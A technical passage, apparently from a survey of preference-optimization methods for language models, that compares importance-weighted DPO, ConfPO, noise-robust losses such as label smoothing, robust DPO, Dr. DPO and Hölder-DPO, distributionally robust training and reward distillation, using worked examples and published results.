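Nguyen and colleagues prove that the weighted loss equals the loss on fresh pairs on average, provided that the original pairs come from the reference policy and both policies can produce the same responses. The gradient of the weighted squared term in the loss's expansion is then proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence. Their derivation holds the weight w constant while taking this gradient, and an implementation should do the same. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by making both responses less likely, which would shrink w towards zero without improving the ranking.

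The four-action problem that showed how the squared term fails at small β is also small enough to check this by hand. For a policy with one softmax parameter per action, one can calculate the cosine similarity between the gradient of the squared term and that of the KL divergence at the optimal policy for each β. A similarity of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles:

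| β | Probability of the second action | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.06 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 97% | −0.04 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 99.98% | −0.05 | 1 |

Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern, with consistently high similarity for the weighted version.

At β = 0.05, a step that reduced the KL divergence would move probability from the second action back to the first, which is more likely under the reference policy. The unweighted term lowers the parameters of both these actions and raises those of the third and fourth, which have no reward. It does this because its pairs follow the reference policy's probabilities, even though the current policy gives three of the actions almost no probability. With weights, a pair of the first and second actions has a weight of 0.0045, while a pair of the second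 and third has a weight of only 0.0000002. The first kind of pair therefore dominates the gradient and points it in the right direction.

### Capping the weights

The weight is a product of ratios over every token in two responses, so it can vary enormously. If the log-ratios of a pair are 6 and 4, its weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and this one pair would overwhelm the rest of its batch. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weight at a value ε:

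w_capped = min(w, ε)

The first version of their paper prints max in this formula, but the text describes a cap, so implementations should use min. With max, large weights would remain, and every pair with a weight below ε would get the same weight ε, as in ordinary DPO.

The cap reduces the variance of the estimate but introduces a bias, because the pairs the policy now favours most count for less than they should. In tests on summaries, setting log ε = 1, which caps the weight at about 2.7, gave the highest win rate, about 92%, and the highest KL divergence.

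Small weights stay unchanged, and they seem to stop the drift. The pair in the first worked example has log-ratios of −1 and −11, so its weight is e⁻¹², or about 0.000006. As training lowers the probabilities of both responses, the pair comes to contribute almost nothing to the loss. Nguyen and colleagues observed that the average ratio fell during training, and they compare the effect to early stopping.

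The optimizer complicates this explanation. Nguyen and colleagues used AdamW, which largely cancels a gradual fall in the overall size of the gradient, so training might barely slow down if every pair's weight shrank together. The change in the pairs' relative weights probably matters more, because it keeps pairs that the policy has already pushed far down from dominating the update.

Whatever the value of ε, the weighted loss has no term for a response that never appears in the dataset, however likely training makes that response. Shared parameters can move probability to such responses, and the weights only reduce the updates that cause this. Nguyen and colleagues see the missing term as an advantage, since the loss doesn't train on responses without labels.

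The weights are also correct only if the reference policy generated the data. UltraFeedback's responses come from other models, so the correct denominator would be their probability under those models, which developers may not have.

### How importance weighting performed

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on TL;DR summaries for two epochs. A gold reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B supplied the labels and judged the results. They compared importance-weighted DPO with ordinary DPO and three variants of it:

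- RPO adds a supervised loss that trains the model to imitate the preferred response.
- χ-PO adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence, to restrain the policy more strongly than KL alone.
- Length-DPO corrects for differences in response length.

With β = 0.01, all the methods except χ-PO and importance weighting drifted far from the reference policy and got worse as training went on. The importance-weighted runs drifted much less and kept improving or levelled off. With β = 0.1, they had the best win rate despite drifting further than the others, so importance weighting does more than limit drift. It also had the highest average win rate across the values of β tested, with three random seeds for each setting.

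The second set of experiments used one epoch at β = 0.05. For the dialogue data, a reward model and a GPT-4 model compared each policy's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. For UltraFeedback, the tests were AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, a benchmark that scores answers out of 10:

| Method | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
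| RPO | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| Length-DPO | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.7% | 5.24 |
| χ-PO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| Importance-weighted DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

Importance weighting beat DPO by about 3 points on dialogue with either judge. The GPT-4 comparison used 256 prompts, so each run's win rate has a standard error of nearly 3 points, but the agreement between the judges makes the gain more credible. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rates of DPO, χ-PO and importance weighting are too close to rank the methods, since a win rate near 6% on 805 prompts has a standard error of 0.8 points.

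RPO's result is also relevant to DPO-Positive because both methods help maintain the probability of preferred responses. RPO does this with a supervised loss, but its dialogue win rate as judged by GPT-4 was 4.6 points below DPO's. Length-DPO ranked second according to the reward model and last according to GPT-4, which is a good reason to use more than one judge when choosing among these losses.

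The summary experiments are the strongest evidence that the method prevents a decline in quality, because they track it over two epochs at several values of β. However, they use only one 3-billion-parameter model, and the same gold reward model for both labeling and judging. Larger models could behave differently, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test any, citing limited computing resources.

### ConfPO: training on the less predictable tokens

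DPO and the losses above use every token of both responses. Yoon and colleagues argue that many of these tokens have little to do with the preference, so changing their probabilities increases the KL divergence without improving the responses. ConfPO ignores the tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

For each response, it averages the probabilities that the current policy gives to the tokens and keeps only the tokens at or below that average. If five tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.40, the average is 0.66, and the method keeps the third and fifth. It then applies the SimPO loss to the selected tokens:

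L = −log σ(βA_w − βA_l − γ)

Here A_w and A_l are the average log-probabilities of the selected tokens in the preferred and rejected responses, and γ is the target margin for the preferred response. The loss has no reference policy. Selecting every token would give ordinary SimPO. ConfPO selected about 40% of the tokens at the start of training, and the share rose to 45% for a Mistral 7B model and 49% for a Llama-3 8B model.

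Yoon and colleagues chose this rule because less predictable tokens tend to have larger gradients. A larger gradient alone is weak evidence that a token matters for the preference. In a softmax, the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 minus its probability, so an unlikely token will usually have a larger gradient in any text.

Their training experiments are more informative. Training on only the predictable tokens produced no improvement in win rate, even though the model learned to separate the preferred and rejected responses. They also tested a version that selected the same share of tokens at random. These are the AlpacaEval 2 win rates for models trained on UltraFeedback:

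| | Mistral 7B, length-controlled | Mistral 7B, raw | Llama-3 8B, length-controlled | Llama-3 8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO (all tokens) | 27.1% | 23.4% | 27.0% | 25.7% |
| Random tokens | 23.3% | 21.4% | 24.0% | 22.8% |
| ConfPO | 28.9% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 32.7% |

Since random selection did worse than using all tokens, the benefit of ConfPO must come from its choice of tokens. The size of the benefit is less clear. For the Llama model, the raw win rate rose by 7 points but the length-controlled rate rose by only 1.3, so longer answers may account for much of the gain. When Yoon and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3 8B, the length-controlled rate rose only from 48.8% to 49.1%.

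The same rule also works with DPO, which then sums the log-ratios of the selected tokens only. This raised the length-controlled win rate from 18.1% to 23.3% for Mistral and from 25.4% to 29.4% for Llama. These gains look larger than those over SimPO, but the comparison is less fair because Yoon and colleagues retrained SimPO themselves but used another team's released checkpoints as the DPO baselines.

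The ConfPO paper tested for overoptimization by training models with SimPO and ConfPO under various hyperparameters and plotting quality against KL divergence. ConfPO's curve was higher for both models, so it gave better answers for the same amount of drift. This is evidence of more efficient training, but a higher curve can still peak, so the result doesn't show that ConfPO can run indefinitely without getting worse.

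The selection rule restrains changes to the preferred response more than changes to the rejected one. When training raises the probability of a token in the preferred response above the average, the token leaves the selection and the loss stops raising its probability. In the rejected response, training lowers the probabilities of the selected tokens, which tends to keep them below the average and therefore in the selection. The loss can keep lowering them, so the probability of the rejected response can still fall without limit, as in DPO.

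## Losses for noisy labels and shifted data

When a policy's ranking of a training pair disagrees with the label, the label may be wrong, perhaps because the rater misread an answer. The label may also be right but come from a kind of prompt or rater that is rare in the data, so the policy has learned little about it. Training should give less weight to pairs with wrong labels, but more weight to correctly labeled rare pairs if such prompts or raters will be more common once the model is in use, which is one kind of distribution shift. Remedies for noisy labels and shifted data therefore change the weights of the same pairs in opposite directions, and using the wrong one can make the policy worse.

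### Telling wrong labels from a shift

The labels alone can't show which problem a dataset has. Suppose nine out of ten raters prefer short answers and the tenth prefers long ones. Their data look exactly like data from raters who all prefer short answers but pick the wrong response 10% of the time.

Any method for noisy labels has to assume which labels are correct. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) explicitly treat the majority's opinion as the truth and the rest as noise to filter out. They think this is often reasonable for instruction following or removing toxic language, but potentially harmful where minority opinions matter, and they recommend distributionally robust methods for those cases.

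A second round of labelling can separate the two cases. Take a random sample of pairs and have raters from the same pool label them again without seeing the first label. If each label is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, two labels agree with probability a = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε), so

ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 68% gives ε = 0.2. With 300 pairs, the standard error of this estimate of ε is a little over 2 percentage points. The estimate will be too high if many pairs are close calls, since raters disagree about those without anyone making a mistake.

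Relabeling some of the pairs with the highest losses also helps. If the new labels mostly contradict the old ones, the old ones were probably wrong, whereas if they mostly agree, the pairs are unusual but correctly labeled. To look for a shift, one can ask the model's intended users to label some of the same pairs, and compare the prompts they write with those in the dataset.

If raters consistently choose the longer answer even when it is worse, collecting more labels won't cancel the error, and a loss that corrects for random flips won't remove it. This bias acts like a shift in preferences, which Fisch and colleagues tested by varying how often the longer summary won.

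### What random flips do to DPO

Randomly flipped labels make preferences look weaker than they are. *ROPO* (2024) proves that if a fraction η of the labels flips, DPO's best estimate of a preference moves from P to P + (1 − 2P)η. For example, if 90% of raters prefer the first response and 20% of the labels flip, the estimate falls to 74%, and the best βm falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The two responses stay in the same order as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

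This result concerns the average over many labels. When each pair has only one label, a flexible enough policy can memorize the flipped labels and keep pushing those pairs' margins in the wrong direction, so noise may do more harm as training continues.

In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), Wu, Xie and colleagues, who also developed β-DPO, measured how label noise affects drift. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, used a sentiment classifier as the gold reward, and plotted reward against KL divergence. With 10% or 30% of the labels flipped, the policy drifted less over one epoch than with clean labels, and it earned less reward. Smaller margins would explain the slower drift. With 40% flipped, lowering β did not restore the performance of the clean run.

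Lowering β did help with a different problem, a poor reference policy. When the reference policy was fine-tuned on poor reviews and the preference data was unchanged, β = 0.01 did better than β = 0.1. If an unusually small β does best in a sweep, it is therefore worth checking the reference policy before the labels.

### Label smoothing and the unbiased correction

Two simple changes to the DPO loss use an assumed flip rate ε. Let L(w,l) be the ordinary loss on a pair, and L(l,w) the loss with the two responses swapped.

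- Label smoothing: (1 − ε)·L(w,l) + ε·L(l,w)
- Unbiased correction: [(1 − ε)·L(w,l) − ε·L(l,w)] / (1 − 2ε)

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed label smoothing in 2023 as conservative DPO (cDPO). *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduced the correction, called robust DPO (rDPO).

Swapping the responses raises the loss by exactly βm, so both formulas simplify. Smoothing equals the DPO loss plus εβm, and the correction equals the DPO loss minus εβm/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.2, the losses on one pair are:

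| βm | DPO | Smoothing | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 1.73 | 2.79 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.50 | −0.24 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.01 | −1.66 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2.00 | −3.33 |

The smoothed loss is lowest where σ(βm) = 1 − ε, which gives βm = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 when ε = 0.2. With β = 0.1, training moves the margin m towards 13.9 and lowers it if it goes higher. This limits the margin much as IPO's finite target does, except that here the target depends on ε.

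The corrected loss has no lower bound. Smoothing subtracts ε from DPO's gradient weight of σ(−βm), while the correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.2, the corrected weight stays above 1/3 however large the margin gets.

The reason to use the correction anyway is its average. With probability 1 − ε the recorded order is right, and with probability ε it is reversed. Averaging the corrected loss over these two cases makes the terms in L(l,w) cancel and leaves exactly L(w,l), the loss on the clean label. Smoothing has no such property, and it weakens preferences that the flips have already weakened. Here are the values that minimize each loss for the pair with a true preference of 90% and a flip rate of 20%, given many labels:

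| | Fitted preference | Best βm |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 90% | 2.20 |
| DPO on flipped labels | 74% | 1.05 |
| Smoothing | 64% | 0.59 |
| Correction | 90% | 2.20 |
| Exact likelihood of flipped labels | 90% | 2.20 |

The last row is the loss −log[(1 − ε)σ(βm) + εσ(−βm)], the negative log-likelihood when labels are flipped with probability ε. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the label-smoothed loss is an upper bound on it. They set it aside because its average over random flips differs from the clean DPO loss, but its minimum is in the right place and it can't fall below −log(1 − ε).

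### Why the correction can overfit

The correction is unbiased only for a policy chosen independently of the labels, but training chooses the policy that minimizes the loss on those same labels. When a pair has one label, the corrected loss keeps falling as the margin in favor of that label grows, even if the label was flipped, so there is no finite optimum. When a pair has several labels, the optimum is finite only if the share of labels that agree is below 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2 and ten raters, there is no finite optimum once eight labels match.

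β also loses much of its hold. Under the correction the gradient levels off at a constant instead of fading, so with an optimizer such as Adam the margins can keep growing at almost any β. Anyone using the correction therefore needs to stop training on measured win rates.

The noise in the loss grows too. For each pair, the standard deviation of the loss over random flips is √(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε) times the size of βm. That factor is 0.67 at a 20% flip rate and 2.4 at 40%. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the correction needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO needs with clean labels, which is 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. Their guarantees assume that the policy's parameters stay within a fixed range and that the reference policy covers the relevant features well, so the guarantees don't apply to runaway margins.

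### How the two corrections performed

In the experiments of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, the correction did much better than this analysis would suggest. They trained GPT-2-large on 10,000 pairs of film reviews and flipped 40% of the labels. These are the mean rewards from a sentiment classifier:

| Updates | DPO, clean labels | DPO | Smoothing | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
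| 400 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The task suits the correction because every pair concerns the same preference, for positive reviews over negative ones. Clean pairs push the policy towards positive reviews and outnumber the flipped pairs, which push it towards negative ones, by 60 to 40. The run also lasted only 1.6 passes over the data, and a score already at 0.99 leaves little room for improvement.

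Smoothing may have failed because it restricted the policy. At ε = 0.4, its target for a single label is only βm = 0.41. But applying smoothing to a separate reward model and then running PPO raised the mean reward from 0.78 to 0.87, though the correction reached 0.94.

They also trained GPT-2-large and Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data without adding flipped labels, and measured how much each method improved the win rate over the starting model. For Llama, the improvement was 45.8% with DPO, 39.2% with smoothing and 51.2% with the correction. The methods ranked in the same order for GPT-2. They picked ε = 0.1 from four candidates by implicit-reward accuracy, which is a poor guide to win rate. They tracked quality by training step, not by KL, so the results don't show whether the correction gives better answers at a given distance from the reference or just moves the model further from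 it in the same number of steps.

### Which way the weights go

Instead of assuming a flip rate, one can weight each pair by its loss. Three pairs with losses of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0 show how much the direction matters. The weights are proportional to e raised to plus or minus the loss, divided by a temperature, which is 1 here:

| Loss on the pair | Equal weights | Weights that grow with loss | Weights that fall with loss |
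|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Weighted average loss | 0.87 | 1.55 | 0.40 |

With growing weights, most of the update teaches the model a mistake if the third pair is mislabeled. Falling weights nearly discard that pair, which is a problem if it is the only one from an important group of users.

The names of the methods are no help, since "distributionally robust" appears in the titles of papers that go in opposite directions. The loss of Wu and colleagues, called Dr. DPO, is

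L = −β′ · log E[exp(h/β′)], with h = log σ(βm)

where the average runs over pairs. Here h is the DPO loss with its sign changed, so the weight on a pair, exp(h/β′) divided by its average, falls as the loss rises. Dr. DPO therefore suits wrong labels. Wu and colleagues describe it as optimizing against the worst case, but their formula picks the reweighting that maximizes the likelihood of the labels, which is the best case. In their own example, a clean pair with h = −0.1 gets a weight of about 2, and a flipped pair with h = −1 gets about 0.

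Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, do prepare for the worst case. Their KLDPO gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(loss/τ), which grows with the loss. Their other method, WDPO, limits the shift by Wasserstein distance, the cost of turning one dataset into another by altering its examples. In practice it adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when the data change slightly:

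L_WDPO = L_DPO + ρ · √(average of ‖∇_z loss(z)‖²)

WDPO takes the gradient with respect to the example z, not the model's parameters. Unlike KLDPO, it doesn't reweight pairs by their losses, but both methods guard against data on which the current policy would do badly.

### How much a misranked pair counts

A pair's weight multiplies its DPO gradient, and the product determines how strongly the pair affects the update. For each method, the table scales this strength to 1 at βm = 0, where every pair starts. The flip rate is 0.2 for methods that need one, and the temperatures τ and β′ are 1.

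| βm | −5 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.013 |
| Smoothing | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1 | −0.27 | −0.64 |
| Correction | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.07 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.017 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.03 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Hölder-DPO (γ = 2) | 0.0007 | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.0007 |
| KLDPO | 148 | 7.4 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.007 |

Smoothing and the correction both let a badly misranked pair keep a strong influence, because they compensate for noise across the whole dataset without identifying individual wrong labels. The exact likelihood, Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO give such a pair almost no influence.

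All pairs have the same weight at the start of training, so these three methods depend on the policy learning the majority pattern before it memorizes the exceptions. They also can't distinguish wrong labels from difficult but correct ones. A policy that starts with a strong bad habit could keep it, because the pairs that would correct it are the ones it misranks most. A larger β′ brings Dr. DPO closer to ordinary DPO and reduces this risk.

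### Dr. DPO with flipped labels

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data with up to 40% of the labels flipped. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the preferred responses in the dataset:

| | No added flips | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Smoothing | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| Correction | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 56.7% | 61.7% |

The correction helped with heavy noise but not without it. Smoothing did worse than DPO in both columns, as it did in the experiments of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues. At a fixed β, smoothing keeps the policy closer to the reference, so it may have done worse partly because the policy moved too little. Checking this would require a comparison at equal KL.

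At least one such comparison exists for Dr. DPO. With 40% of the labels flipped, its final KL divergence was 7.96, compared with 8.32 for DPO, so its 12.7-point advantage did not come from drifting further. The comparison has only one point for each method, so it doesn't show where either would have peaked.

Strangely, Dr. DPO also did better with flipped labels than without, even though its accuracy on the test pairs fell from 66.2% to 58.8%, as expected. Perhaps the run on the original labels had already passed its best point and the flips slowed the other run, but the difference could also be noise in the runs or the judging. This result is a reason for caution about the size of the gain. On Llama-2-13B the advantage over DPO was smaller, 63.7% against 59.1%.

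Dr. DPO takes one extra line of code, and Wu and colleagues recommend β′ = 1 as a default. The line is easy to get wrong on limited hardware because the average inside the logarithm compares the pairs in a batch with one another. If the code processes one pair at a time and accumulates the gradients, the formula reduces to ordinary DPO. With four pairs at a time, each is compared with only three others.

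### Hölder-DPO and estimating the noise rate

Hölder-DPO takes the idea of ignoring misranked pairs further. Its practical loss averages

−(1 + γ)·σ(βm)^γ + γ·σ(βm)^(1+γ)

over the pairs, where γ controls how strongly it discounts those that look mislabelled. With the default γ = 2, the loss for a pair runs from 0 when the policy ranks it completely wrong to −1 when it ranks it completely right. It resembles a smooth count of correct rankings, so no single pair can dominate it. The push on the margin is proportional to σ(βm)^γ · σ(−βm)², which vanishes at both ends.

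Statisticians call a method redescending if an outlier's influence shrinks to zero as the outlier becomes more extreme. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that Hölder-DPO has this property and claim that no earlier method does, including Dr. DPO. However, the gradient that Wu and colleagues derive for Dr. DPO contains the factor σ(βm)^(1/β′), which also goes to zero for a badly misranked pair. The two methods therefore seem to differ in degree. With the default settings, the weight that a pair gets in Hölder-DPO's gradient is the square of its weight in Dr. DPO's, up to a constant factor.

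Its more distinctive feature is an estimate of the flip rate from the trained model. With σ_i = σ(βm_i) for pair i, the formula simplifies to

ε̂ = 1 − mean(σ) · mean(σ^γ) / mean(σ^(1+γ))

If the policy gives 80% of the recorded labels a probability of 1 and the rest a probability of 0, the estimate is 0.2. (The paper prints the minimum of this formula and zero, but it should be the maximum, because the minimum can never be positive.) The method then sorts the pairs by σ_i and marks the fraction ε̂ with the lowest values as mislabelled.

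The estimate also counts correct labels that the model only slightly favors. Suppose all the labels are correct, and the model gives half of them a probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.6. With γ = 2, the formula gives 0.09 instead of 0. Fujisawa and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a good model gives a negligible probability to flipped labels and only to those.

They tested the method on film reviews with GPT-2-large, using ten random seeds and flipping 10% to 40% of the labels. Hölder-DPO had the highest mean reward at every flip rate, and it kept improving after the other methods had levelled off. Its estimate of the flip rate was accurate up to 20% and too low beyond that. At a true rate of 40%, the settings compared as follows:

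| γ | Mean reward | Estimated flip rate | Marked pairs that were really flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% |

The unbiased correction scored below Hölder-DPO here, although Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had measured 0.99 for it with the same model, kind of data and flip rate. Fujisawa and colleagues trained for three epochs instead of 1.6. Longer training can do more harm when the loss has no lower bound, so overfitting could explain the difference, but so could other settings, such as the flip rate given to the correction.

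For larger models, they used a multilingual dialogue dataset with 40% of the labels flipped, and trained low-rank adapters on compressed versions of the models. GPT-4 judged the answers:

| | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| Correction | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

The methods rank in the same order for both models, but the gains are modest for such a high flip rate. In their smaller dialogue experiments, they processed four pairs at a time and accumulated gradients over eight steps. If they computed Dr. DPO's average within each group of four, the comparison disadvantaged that method. In the film-review test, they tracked quality over training steps but did not plot it against KL.

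### Cleaning the data instead

Hölder-DPO may be more useful for finding suspicious pairs than as the final loss. Fujisawa and colleagues trained Phi-2, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on Anthropic's original dialogue data and estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. After they removed the suspicious pairs, every method did better. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data.

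Many of the removed pairs they inspected had prompts that a model should refuse, but both responses gave the information. Raters ranked such pairs inconsistently because neither answer was acceptable. Flipping the labels would not fix these pairs, and deleting them leaves fewer examples of unsafe prompts. Writing a refusal for each prompt and labeling the new pair would be better, especially since Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of similar answers to unsafe prompts can make a model refuse less often.

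*PLC-DPO* (2026) considers this third possibility, that a pair carries no useful preference. It points out that most methods treat a label as either clean or flipped. A related method, RE-PO, estimates how likely each label is to be correct and trains on both orders, weighting each by its probability of being correct. For a pair with βm = −2 and a flip rate of 20%, Bayes' rule gives a 35% chance that the recorded label is correct. But two nearly equal responses have no correct order to recover, and *PLC-DPO* argues that training should leave such pairs out of the preference update.

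Other recent work changes how the weights are set. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a function that weights each pair, and adjusts it using a second objective while the language model trains. This avoids choosing a formula in advance, but the result depends on whether the second objective measures the right thing. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) restricts the penalty to tokens that it rates as risky. With 20% of the labels flipped, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell less than that of the methods it was compared with. A smaller fall is a weaker result than a higher win rate, because wrong labels also do less harm to a method that learns less from the labels overall.

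Summaries of these methods are not always reliable. For example, *PORT* (2026) says Dr. DPO sets its weights from estimated noise rates, but Wu and colleagues say they developed it partly to avoid estimating those rates. The sign in front of the loss in the weight formula is a better guide to a method than a summary of it.

### Training for shifted preferences

Xu and colleagues tested two robust methods, KLDPO and WDPO, by training on one preference and evaluating on another. In the simplest test, they trained a GPT-2 model on labels that mostly rewarded text expressing fear and gave anger a 10% share. As the evaluation moved towards anger, DPO's score dropped sharply, while KLDPO's and WDPO's stayed stable.

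For a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a mixture of two qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, scored by the reward model ArmoRM. They then evaluated it on five ArmoRM scores, including overall ratings. Three of the five had not been used in training. KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five for each of three training mixtures. All the scores came from the same reward model, so its errors could have favoured one method in every comparison.

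They also trained three Llama models on ArmoRM's overall score and tested them on a standard set of benchmarks. The selection below gives the share of the available score, with the better of the reported KLDPO settings for each entry:

| | DPO | KLDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, 1B | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Instruction following, 3B | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruction following, 8B | 0.62 | 0.75 |
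| Mathematics, 3B | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Mathematics, 8B | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Multistep reasoning, 8B | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The gains in instruction following are large, but the 8B model got worse at multistep reasoning. The instruction-tuned 8B model scored 0.03 in mathematics after DPO, which suggests that DPO damaged an ability the model already had. The main results don't include the models before preference training, so they don't show how much of the models' ability came from KLDPO rather than from earlier training.

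In a small check for overtraining in this experiment, the 1B model trained with DPO scored 0.08, 0.07 and 0.06 on mathematics after two, four and six epochs, while its instruction-following score stayed at 0.48. The KLDPO and WDPO models were trained for two epochs, the best stopping point for DPO. The comparison is therefore fair to DPO, but it doesn't show whether the robust methods would have declined with more training. Xu and colleagues' main experiments don't plot quality against KL either.

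Under the available guarantees, worst-case training needs more data than DPO. For a simple class of policies, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the parameter error that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of pairs, compared with the square root for DPO, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of 4. They consider it an open question whether the robust methods can achieve a faster rate.

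The temperature τ also needs to be chosen carefully, because at low values a single wrong label could dominate an update. Xu and colleagues used τ between 0.005 and 0.1. A pair whose loss is higher by 0.05 gets 1.6 times the weight at τ = 0.1 and 22,000 times the weight at τ = 0.005. There is little evidence about datasets with both noisy labels and a shift, since none of the main tests by Xu and colleagues added flipped labels, and the tests of Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO did not include a shift.

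When developers know which groups or prompt types matter, weighting whole groups is safer than weighting single pairs. Group Robust Preference Optimization, which Xu and colleagues cite as earlier work, computes a separate DPO loss for each group and gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses. Random label flips at a similar rate in every group raise each group's average loss by a similar amount, so they affect the weights much less than they would if single pairs were weighted. A group with unusually careless raters would still get too much weight, but the relabelled sample can reveal this if it covers each group.

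## Distilling a reward model into the policy

A preference label shows which response won but not by how much. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) found in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* that the two responses have equal scores in about 17% of UltraFeedback's pairs. If such a pair is labeled, DPO still pushes its margin wider without limit. Reward distillation takes the size of the preference from an explicit reward model. It trains the policy until the differences between its implicit rewards match the differences between the reward model's scores.

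### The procedure and the loss

The version that Fisch and colleagues analyse has three steps:

1. Train a reward model r on the comparisons, as in the first stage of RLHF.
2. Score both responses in every training pair, once, before policy training begins.
3. Train the policy to minimize the average of [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βm]², where m is the log-ratio margin of y₁ over y₂.

The order of the two responses does not matter, because swapping them reverses the sign of both the score difference and the margin. The third step therefore needs only scores, not preference labels.

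Suppose the reward model gives two responses scores of 2.0 and 0.8. The difference is 1.2, so with β = 0.1 the loss reaches zero at m = 12:

| Margin m | Distillation loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.44 | 0.693 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.263 |
| 15 | 0.09 | 0.201 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.127 |
| 40 | 7.84 | 0.018 |

At m = 15 the distillation loss is 0.09, and its gradient pulls the margin back towards 12. DPO would still push the margin up.

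IPO is a special case of reward distillation in which every preferred response scores 1 and every rejected one scores 0. Using a reward model's scores instead fixes IPO's problem with ranked responses. If C scores 1.2 more than B, and B scores 1.0 more than A, then C scores 2.2 more than A, so the target for the pair of C and A is consistent with the other two.

Distillation adds a modest amount of computation. Scoring a response takes one pass through the reward model, which is much faster than generating a response, and all the responses can be scored in parallel. The training code is then almost the same as for DPO.

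### What the main theorem guarantees

Fisch and colleagues prove that the policy that minimizes the distillation loss also maximizes the RLHF objective for the same reward r and β. The theorem requires finite scores, a reference policy that gives every response some probability, and training data that cover every possible pair of responses to every prompt. It doesn't require raters to follow the Bradley–Terry model.

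The RLHF optimum satisfies βm = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) for every pair, so its distillation loss is zero. Any policy with zero loss must have the same margins on every pair, so its probabilities can differ from the optimum's only by a common factor. Since probabilities add up to one, that factor is 1 and the two policies are identical.

With real data, the condition about covering every pair always fails. Take three responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, and set β = 1 to keep the numbers readable. The reward model has scored the first two at 2.0 and 0.8, and the third isn't in the data:

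| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Distillation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.740 | 0.223 | 0.037 | 0 |
| Policy B | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.900 | 0 |

Policy A is the RLHF optimum if the correct score for y₃ is −1. Policy B generates y₃ 90% of the time but has the same loss, because y₁ is still 3.32 times as likely as y₂. The squared loss depends only on margins between scored responses, so it leaves the probabilities of unseen responses as unconstrained as DPO does.

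Fisch and colleagues also show that on a single pair, the optimal log-probability of the rejected response is finite under distillation, whereas DPO would drive it towards minus infinity. But they derive this finite value by taking the preferred response's probability as given, and the distillation loss, like IPO's, doesn't determine that probability.

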